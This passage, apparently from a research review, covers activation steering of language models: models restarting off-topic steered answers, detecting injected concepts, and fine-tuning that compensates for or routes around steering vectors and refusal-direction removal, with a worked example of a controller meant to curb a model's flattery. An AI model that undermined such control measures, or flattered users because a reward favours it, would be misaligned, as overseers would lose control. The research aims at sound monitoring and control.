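| Random latents of similar activity switched off | 7.9% | 4.2% |

The instruction was to stop and get back on track if the model noticed itself going off topic. It made the model restart more often, but about half of the restarts led to a better answer with or without the instruction.

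The experimenters found the 26 latents by comparing the model's activity on normal question-answer pairs with its activity on shuffled pairs, in which each answer belonged to another question. Switching these latents off cut recoveries by about a quarter, so they contribute to restarting. But most restarts still happened with them off, and only about half of the latents were clearly more active on the shuffled pairs. The experimenters do not claim to have found a dedicated circuit for monitoring.

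### What triggers a restart and what sustains it

A model might restart its answer because it detects the steering in its activations, or because it has just read an irrelevant paragraph. To find out which, McKenzie and colleagues placed the opening of a steered, off-topic response at the start of a new answer by the same model, then let the model continue without steering.

Without steering, the model restarted after an off-topic opening in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the opening's length, compared with 2% to 3% when it answered the same questions under steering. About 95% of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, against about 50% of the steered ones. The comparison is rough because the experimenters kept only aggregate figures for the steered runs. Even so, off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, and active steering makes the correction less effective.

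Two experiments that did not involve steering suggest that this is an ordinary skill. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that all the models it tested could correct errors planted in their reasoning, including models whose developers had not advertised such training. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models corrected a planted error in 27% of continuations.

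A restart alone doesn't explain how the model stays on topic afterwards, since the vector keeps pushing at every token. Perhaps the corrected text keeps the answer on course, because models tend to continue in the direction of what they have just written. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 episodes of recovery, scoring only the later part of the text under steering:

- With no helpful text before it, the steered text scored 8.7.
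- After an on-topic passage as long as the model's own correction, it scored 30.4.
- The text that the model had actually written after correcting itself scored 54.5.

Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about 22 of the 46 points of improvement. The rest has several possible explanations. An explicit correction may be better context than a generic passage, because it names the wrong topic and rejects it. The act of correcting may also engage internal mechanisms that resist steering. Selection could also explain some of the gap. An episode counts as a recovery only if the later attempt scored higher, which favors the 447 episodes over the generic passages, since those were not selected for improvement.

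Deliberate resistance would require the model to detect the steering itself and act against it for that reason. The restarts do not show this, because the same model restarts more often when there is no steering to resist. An internal countermeasure might contribute to the unexplained half of the later recovery, but no experiment has identified one.

Internal resistance to steering need not be deliberate either. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that natural activations lie in separate basins, and that successive layers pull a displaced activation back into one of them. On this account, steering changes behaviour by moving an activation from one basin to another. A smaller push would fade across the layers before the model wrote anything.

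### Detecting an injected concept

Some models can report that something has changed their activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that researchers might inject "thoughts" into them, then steered them towards random words and asked whether they detected anything. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It never claimed to detect an injected thought in 100 trials without one.

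Lindsey counted a detection only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, so the model could not have inferred the injection from its own words. One response that failed this test looks much like the restarts in Llama-3.3-70B. The model denied any injection, wrote "amphitheaters" where it made no sense, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer.

The 20% may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual rather than to steering in particular. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they left the model's activations unchanged and instead wrote in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections too. Even when given both as answer choices, the models could not reliably tell these prompts from injections.

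Training a model to detect steering can make it less resistant to steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to detect and name injected concepts. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, improved its detection rate from 7.9% to 95.5% on concepts that were not in the training data, with no false alarms. They then steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the intended wrong answer more often after the detection training than before. The increase ranged from 4 to 25 percentage points, with Qwen 2.5 32B rising from 21% to 35%.

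This exaggerates how much more steerable the models became, because at high strengths the original models often wrote gibberish, which does not count as the intended wrong answer, while the retrained models stayed fluent. Still, the rate of intended wrong answers should have fallen if detecting the steering had helped the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that the signal used to report steering does not feed back into the answer to counteract it, and that resistance probably needs its own training objective.

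### Teaching a model to restart

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether training could teach Llama-3.1-8B to recover, since it rarely restarted by itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote example responses that went off topic, acknowledged the mistake and then answered the question. The researchers trained Llama only on the acknowledgement and the answer, so that it would learn to correct a digression without learning to digress. They mixed these examples with normal answers, in proportions from 10% to 90%, and then steered the trained models.

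Llama restarted more often when the training included more correction examples, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. The examples covered the same 38 questions as the main experiment, so unfamiliar questions are unlikely to be the reason. Llama may have learned the wording of a correction without learning how to correct its answer. Or the continued steering may limit how good any second attempt can be, which is plausible because Llama-3.3-70B has a far higher success rate without steering.

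The source of the training examples could matter too. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models to recognise and correct planted errors in multiplication and Sudoku. One model recognised 94% of the planted Sudoku errors but only 8% of the errors that a normally trained copy had made. Wu and colleagues think this helps explain why reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on its own mistakes, teaches self-correction better. Llama's training examples came from another model rather than from its own mistakes, and steering was off throughout the training.

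### Whether ordinary training strengthens recovery

Ordinary training can improve a model's reports about its activations. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*) asked OLMo 3 32B to identify which of nine sentences they had perturbed. Early in pretraining, a simple classifier could read the answer from the activations with 98.3% accuracy, while the model answered at chance (11.1%). By the end of base training, the model's accuracy had reached 89.6%.

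Later stages of training also affect detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested successive versions of a related model, OLMo-3.1-32B. After supervised fine-tuning, the model claimed to detect injections more often when there was none. After preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, its detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by about 10 percentage points. Neither study measured recovery, and the experiments of Fonseca Rivera and Africa show that detection doesn't imply recovery.

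Whether a model learns to recover should depend on the type of training. Supervised fine-tuning uses reference answers, even with steering on, so the model is never trained to recover from its own off-topic text. Reinforcement learning under steering trains the model on its own answers, including any that recover. If 3.8% of answers recover, and recoveries are independent, a group of eight answers contains at least one recovery about 27% of the time (1 − 0.962⁸). If the reward favours answers that address the question, GRPO would tend to give the recovered answer a positive advantage and make recovery more likely. This is an inference, and no one has yet reported such an experiment on endogenous steering resistance.

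A convincing test would train two copies of a model on the same questions with the same reward, steering only one of them during training and giving neither any examples of restarting. It would then steer both copies at the same strengths. McKenzie and colleagues instead recalibrated the strength for each trained version of Llama, which makes restarts easier to compare but hides any resistance that appears before the first restart. The test should measure the quality of the final answer, since a model can produce more restart phrases without succeeding more often.

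The test would also have to rule out compensation in the weights. A model that had compensated would be less affected from its first sentence, before it had any off-topic text to read, and would overshoot when steering was off. Its advantage should shrink against vectors not used in training, whereas a general skill of recovery should carry over to them. The experimenters could isolate that skill by giving both copies the same off-topic opening, keeping steering on with an unfamiliar vector, and comparing how often each returns to the question and stays there.

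Even a positive result with concrete topics might not apply to the company's controller. Flattery is a manner of answering, much like the abstract concepts that McKenzie and colleagues excluded. An answer that is too plain still addresses the question, so it gives the model much less of a mismatch to react to than a paragraph about body positions does. The company would therefore have to repeat the test with its own vector.

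## Finding which learner changed and retuning the controller

Suppose the company switches to a stronger vector, which at first lowers flattery from 60 to 20. After a month of more training, steered answers score 45. The weights may have compensated for the vector, the vector may have lost its effect through drift, or training may have made the model more flattering for reasons unrelated to steering. Each cause needs a different repair, but the steered score would be 45 in all three cases.

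Interface engineers face the same problem. In the one-dimensional model, the cursor depends only on the product DE. A rise in the product from 0.5 to 1 could mean that the user doubled E, the decoder doubled D, or both changed, and the engineer knows only D.

### Estimating a person's encoder

Madduri estimated E by linear regression. For each 20 seconds of data, during which the decoder stayed fixed, the thesis fits

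u = F₀·(target position) + F₁·(target velocity) + B₀·(position error) + B₁·(velocity error) + β

where u is the list of 64 muscle signals and β is resting activity. The F matrices describe how the person responds to the target, and the B matrices describe how the person corrects mistakes. Each input has a horizontal and a vertical part, so the regression estimates 64 × 8 = 512 coefficients, plus the 64 resting levels, from 1,200 samples.

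To check the fit, Madduri reconstructed the muscle signals from the estimated encoder, passed them through the decoder, and compared the result with the real cursor using R², which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. R² averaged 0.72 for position and 0.75 for velocity. It was −0.44 and −2.33 when the muscle signals were shuffled in time.

The linear encoder therefore captures much of what moved the cursor. But the comparison covers only two cursor coordinates, and the decoder ignores most of the possible patterns in 64 signals, so the estimate could be wrong about a lot of muscle activity and still score well. Accuracy also dropped when Madduri fitted 60 seconds of data at once, and Madduri acknowledges in the thesis that the encoder model doesn't generalise well.

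The estimates differed more between the start and end of a trial than between neighbouring 20-second windows, which Madduri considers consistent with directed change. If the estimates had only scattered around a fixed encoder, the two differences would have been about equal, so the result is evidence against measurement noise alone. But an undirected random walk would produce the same pattern.

### Why the estimate doesn't settle who changed

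Waggoner argues that this method recovers how the user and decoder behave together but generally can't identify how the user adapted. A quantity is identifiable if different values would lead to different observations. Identifiability can fail here in two ways.

An unchanged user can appear to change, because the fitted encoder depends on the situations the user meets, and the decoder influences those. Suppose a user responds to an error x with a muscle signal equal to x, but never stronger than 1. The fitted slope is 1 if the errors are ±0.5, but only 0.5 if they are ±2, because the signals are then limited to ±1. A decoder that improves and makes the errors smaller could therefore double the estimated slope while the user follows the same rule.

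A changing user can also appear fixed, which Waggoner proves by constructing an example. One user has a constant encoder E\*. Another has the encoder E\* + Δ, where Δ varies within each window so that

Σ Δxxᵀ = 0

with x the list of inputs and the sum running over the samples. The second user's changes cancel out in the regression, which returns E\* for both. For instance, if x alternates between 1 and −1, and a person's encoder is 1.2 for ten seconds and 0.8 for the next ten, the estimate is 1.0.

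The theorem means that the fitted encoders alone can't determine the user's learning, but it may still be recoverable from the raw recordings. In the last example, the muscle signals would miss the fitted line by 0.2 every time, and an engineer would notice this if there were little noise.

Waggoner attributes the problem to the experiment's design and suggests three remedies. Engineers could add small random changes to the decoder, so that the situations vary for reasons unrelated to the user. They could fit a model of the user's hidden state that restricts how that state may change. Or they could run longer experiments and restart the decoder less often.

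### Crossing old and new weights with steering

A model developer can avoid much of this inference by saving the old weights and testing them again. The company freezes both versions of the model and scores each with steering off and on. It uses the same prompts every time, since live customers would ask different questions as the answers changed. It then extracts a new vector from the new weights, scales it to the old vector's length, and tests that too. These scores are invented:

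| | Steering off | Old vector | New vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 60 | 20 | not yet tested |
| New weights | 75 | 45 | 25 |

The steered score has risen by 25 points, from 20 to 45. The rise has two parts:

change with steering off = 75 − 60 = 15

effect lost by the old vector = (60 − 20) − (75 − 45) = 10

The new vector brings the score down to 25, so re-extraction recovers 20 of the 25 points lost under steering. Drift caused only 10 points of the rise, because the old vector had lost 10 points of its effect. The other 10 points were recovered because the new vector lowers flattery by 50 points, 10 more than the old one ever did, and this hides part of the change in the weights. If someone switches steering off, the model will still score 75.

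The remaining combination to test is the new vector on the old weights. If the old model's score drops from 60 to 10, the new vector is more effective on both models, perhaps because the company extracted it from better examples. If the score drops only to 30, each vector works best on the weights it came from, as expected after drift.

The company also needs enough answers per cell to detect the lost effect. If individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 25, then 400 answers per cell give each score a standard error of 1.25. The lost effect combines four scores, so its standard error is 2.5, and a loss of 10 points is four times that. With only 25 answers per cell, the standard error of the lost effect would be 10, as large as the loss itself.

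### Reading the pattern

The next table shows how each process alone would change the scores of a model that started at 60 without steering and 20 with it. These scores are also invented, and are calculated assuming that effects add.

| Process | Steering off | Old vector | New vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Absorption | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Direction drift | 60 | 45 | 20 |
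| Routing around | 60 | 45 | between 20 and 45 |

The company's scores look like compensation combined with drift. But the 15-point rise with steering off doesn't prove compensation, because customers reward flattery, so training might have raised the score anyway. To check, the company could train a second copy from the old weights without steering. If that copy also reaches 75, steering did not cause the rise, and if it stays at 60, steering caused all of it. Absorption needs the same comparison, since training without steering can also make a model plainer.

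Drift and routing around are harder to separate. A difference of means picks up whatever distinguishes flattering from plain answers in the current model, including a new internal path, so a new vector that works is consistent with either process. It may help to add the old vector with its sign reversed, to push towards flattery. If the model has kept the old path and gained another, the reversed vector should still make answers more flattering. After drift, the old vector should have less effect in both directions. This is an inference, and vectors don't always have symmetrical effects.

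### Re-extraction in real models

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering* did not apply steering again after training, so it lacks the last column of the test. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, which tested defences for chat models. They measured how often a model complied with harmful requests when they removed the refusal direction from its activations, using both the original model's direction and the trained model's own.

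| Model | Before training | Refusal training: original direction | Refusal training: own direction | Training with removal: original direction | Training with removal: own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 90.4% | 20.7% | 73.3% | 0.0% | 36.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 92.5% | 70.8% | 83.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 78.9% | 75.6% | 77.5% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Ordinary refusal training reduced the original direction's effect by about 70 points in Llama2, and extracting a new direction recovered 53 of them. In Gemma, the same training reduced the effect by only 3 points. So the loss from drift can be large or negligible.

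The last two columns come from models that trained with the refusal direction removed at random layers and tokens, so they had to learn to refuse without it. In Llama3 and Gemma, removing either direction afterwards had little effect. When Llama3 trained on the same examples with the direction left in place, removing its own direction afterwards still led to harmful compliance in 77.7% of cases. The difference therefore came from removing the direction during training, and the result looks like routing around.

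*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering* recommends steering at inference time where possible, because a developer can recompute the vector after fine-tuning. This is good advice if the direction has only drifted, but a new vector may also fail if the model has learned to produce the behaviour despite the steering.

### Adaptive steering of a frozen model

Several steering methods adjust their strength automatically. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate that decides how strongly to steer each token. If T(h) is the activation after ordinary steering, the gated version is

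h′ = (1 − g)h + g·T(h)

with g = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵀh + b))

so g lies between 0 (no steering) and 1 (full steering). The settings θ and b come from a classifier that learns, at each layer, to separate the activations of 32 unwanted sentences from those of 32 neutral ones.

The researchers tested the gate on toxic text. They chose the strengths that reduced toxicity most while keeping two measures of damage, perplexity on ordinary text and MMLU score, within fixed limits. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the toxicity score fell from 25.5% to 13.7% with an ordinary difference-of-means vector and to 8.6% with the gate. In the 7B version, it fell from 29.4% to 14.2% with the vector and to 9.8% with the gate.

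In all these tests, the model's weights stayed frozen and the gate stopped learning before use. The steering strength therefore adapts to the text, but neither the model nor the gate learns from the other. A model trained with such a gate in place might learn to exploit it by producing flattery from activations that the gate classifies as neutral.

Nguyen and Vu's controller also works on a frozen model. In a randomly initialised network with 150 layers, proportional control alone left a persistent error. Adding the integral term removed it but caused a large overshoot. The company's rule for updating ε, which adds a share of each new error to the strength, is integral control over the course of training. Integral control works well against a constant disturbance, but the weights of a model in training can change in response to every increase in strength.

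### Experiments in which both sides change

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* trained a model's weights and its steering together. A low-rank adapter changed the weights, and a small network at each layer computed a steering shift from the activations. Gradient descent adjusted both to reduce the same loss, so the two learners shared a goal.

Without further constraints, the steering matrix and the weight update learned much the same thing. In a simplified version of one layer, let R be the correction the output still needs, F the inputs to the trained weight matrix, and Y the layer's output. Early in training, the steering matrix grows in proportion to RYᵀ and the weight update in proportion to RFᵀ. If these two products have the same main directions, both push the output the same way. The researchers found this overlap in a Llama model.

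They then removed from the steering any output direction that the weight update already used. The table gives the share of GSM8K problems each model solved.

| Model | Weights only | Steering only | Both | Both, without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 22.6% | 21.6% | 22.8% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.6% | 37.3% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 31.8% | 31.3% | 31.1% | 31.1% |

The gains are small, and there are none in Llama. For a controller, the constraint may be more useful for separating the two learners' contributions. If weight updates can't write along v at the steered layer, they can't directly cancel the steering there, though they could still cancel it at other layers or bypass it.

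Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, studied learners with opposing effects. Every four training steps, they re-estimated the refusal direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. During some of the training on harmful requests, they removed this direction from the model's activations while still training it to refuse. Re-estimation kept the direction current as the weights changed, while the training taught the model to refuse without it.

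After training, the models mostly kept refusing harmful requests without the refusal direction. When the experimenters removed the direction in a test, Llama3-8B gave harmful answers in 10.4% of cases, compared with 50.8% after the same training without removal. For Mistral-7B the figures were 21.1% and 70.0%. General ability hardly changed. The method was meant to make the models less dependent on the direction, and it did so even though the experimenters re-estimated the vector every four steps. A controller whose target conflicts with training could lose its influence in the same way.

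Xie and colleagues also tried re-estimating the direction during training, but this worked much worse than keeping it fixed. After training with re-estimation, removing Llama3's own direction led to harmful compliance in 75.8% of cases, compared with 0.2% after training with a fixed direction. They found that the re-estimated directions were unstable and often failed to control refusals at all. Yu and colleagues did not have this problem, but the two set-ups differ in too many ways to say why.

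None of these experiments has a controller that adjusts its strength to reach a target score while the model trains on its own steered answers. One that did would need at least four runs from the same starting weights:

| | Weights frozen | Weights training |
|---|---|---|
| Strength fixed | Effect of steering alone | How the model adapts to a constant push |
| Strength adapting | How the controller behaves alone | Co-adaptation |

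A fifth run would replay the strengths recorded in the co-adaptation run to another copy of the model, with the training examples in a different order. That copy would receive the same pushes regardless of what it did. If ratings rose less than in the original run, the original model had gained something from the controller's responses. The experimenters should repeat every run several times, score saved weights with steering off and on, and use a second measure of flattery that the controller never sees.

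They should also compare a reward that is neutral about flattery with one that favours it. The tug-of-war arithmetic gives a prediction for the second case. With no effort penalties and learning rates a and b for the model and the controller, the weights' contribution grows at each step by

ab(m − c) / (a + b)

where m and c are the two targets. If a is 0.1, tripling b from 0.1 to 0.3 speeds up this growth by half. A faster controller would hold the steered score closer to its target but build up a larger rebound.

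### How often to re-estimate the vector

Refusal directions drifted fastest in the first epoch of fine-tuning, so the company should extract new vectors more often early in training, though it shouldn't install every one. Xie and colleagues accepted a direction only if adding it caused refusals and removing it prevented them. The company could apply the same two checks to flattery vectors and replace the old one only if the new one does clearly better on the current weights. A projection constraint would reduce the need for replacements.

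The case for replacing a vector gradually comes only from neural interfaces, and no comparable experiment has shown that a language model benefits from it. Monkeys formed no stable map when researchers refitted the decoder every day, while the gradual updates of SmoothBatch let people keep learning. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of interfaces that decode speech from the brain, warns that rapid updates can destabilise what a user has learned.

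If the push is constant, the company can extract the vector with steering on, provided the model reads the same texts. The push adds εv to both averages at the steered layer, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. A gate steers flattering text more than plain text, which shrinks the measured difference along v, so the company should extract the vector with the gate off.

### How fast to change the strength

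Madduri's participants did better with a decoder that adapted slowly, and the equations for two learners put an upper limit on their combined speed of adaptation. Both results suggest averaging several batches before changing ε, though neither comes from a language model.

The company should also measure the score right after each change in strength, before training can offset the change. Suppose the company increases the strength and the score drops at once from 45 to 37, then climbs back to 43 over the next hundred training steps. A single measurement at the end would show a drop of only 2 points. With both measurements, the company would see that the increase lowered the score by 8 points and that the score then rose by 6. Before increasing the strength again, it should find out whether training is offsetting the controller's effect.

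### How to cap or penalise it

*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* capped the steering strength at 20 because stronger steering made the robots worse at their tasks. That model was frozen. When the model is training, a cap also limits the rebound, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between steering and the reward. If steering can lower the score by at most 40 points and training aims for a score of 60, the unsteered score can rise to 100, which brings the steered score back to 60. The company should therefore treat reaching the cap as a sign that it needs to change the reward.

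A penalty can also apply only to certain text. In one version of their method, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train the gate and the steering together and penalise any change to the activations on neutral text. Without this penalty, the gate opened almost fully for every token. A general penalty on steering strength would shift work to the model's weights if both learners share a goal, but the only experimental evidence for this comes from people using a muscle interface.

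### When to freeze one learner

The company should freeze the weights while it compares vectors, because otherwise the model changes between measurements. It should freeze the controller to test whether the controller still needs to adapt. If the steered score stays on target for at least as many steps as the model takes to offset a push, a fixed strength is enough, and later results will be easier to interpret. In neural interfaces, freezing a settled classifier did no detectable harm, but those users were hardly learning, so the finding is weak evidence about a model in training.

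### When to test with steering off

The company should test with steering off before training starts, at every saved checkpoint, after any change to the data or the reward, and before it removes the controller or releases the model. In language models, preventative steering on harmless data left models with less of a trait than they started with, and only a test without the vector could reveal this. For steering written into the weights, which nobody can simply switch off, *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering* recommends testing the behaviour again after further training.

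Between full tests, the company could use Waggoner's idea of random changes and halve the strength for a random half of the prompts. In the invented example, halving it would have raised the score by 20 points on the old weights but raises it by only 15 on the new ones. With 400 answers in each half, the standard error of the gap between the two halves' scores is about 1.8 points, so a single check gives only a rough warning and a reliable one takes several. Changing the strength by only a tenth would disturb training less, but the gap would then fall from 4 points on the old weights to 3 on the new ones, too little to notice.

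In reinforcement learning, all answers to the same prompt should be steered with the same strength. Otherwise, if customers prefer flattery, GRPO would tend to favour the less steered answers, and the test itself would reinforce flattery.
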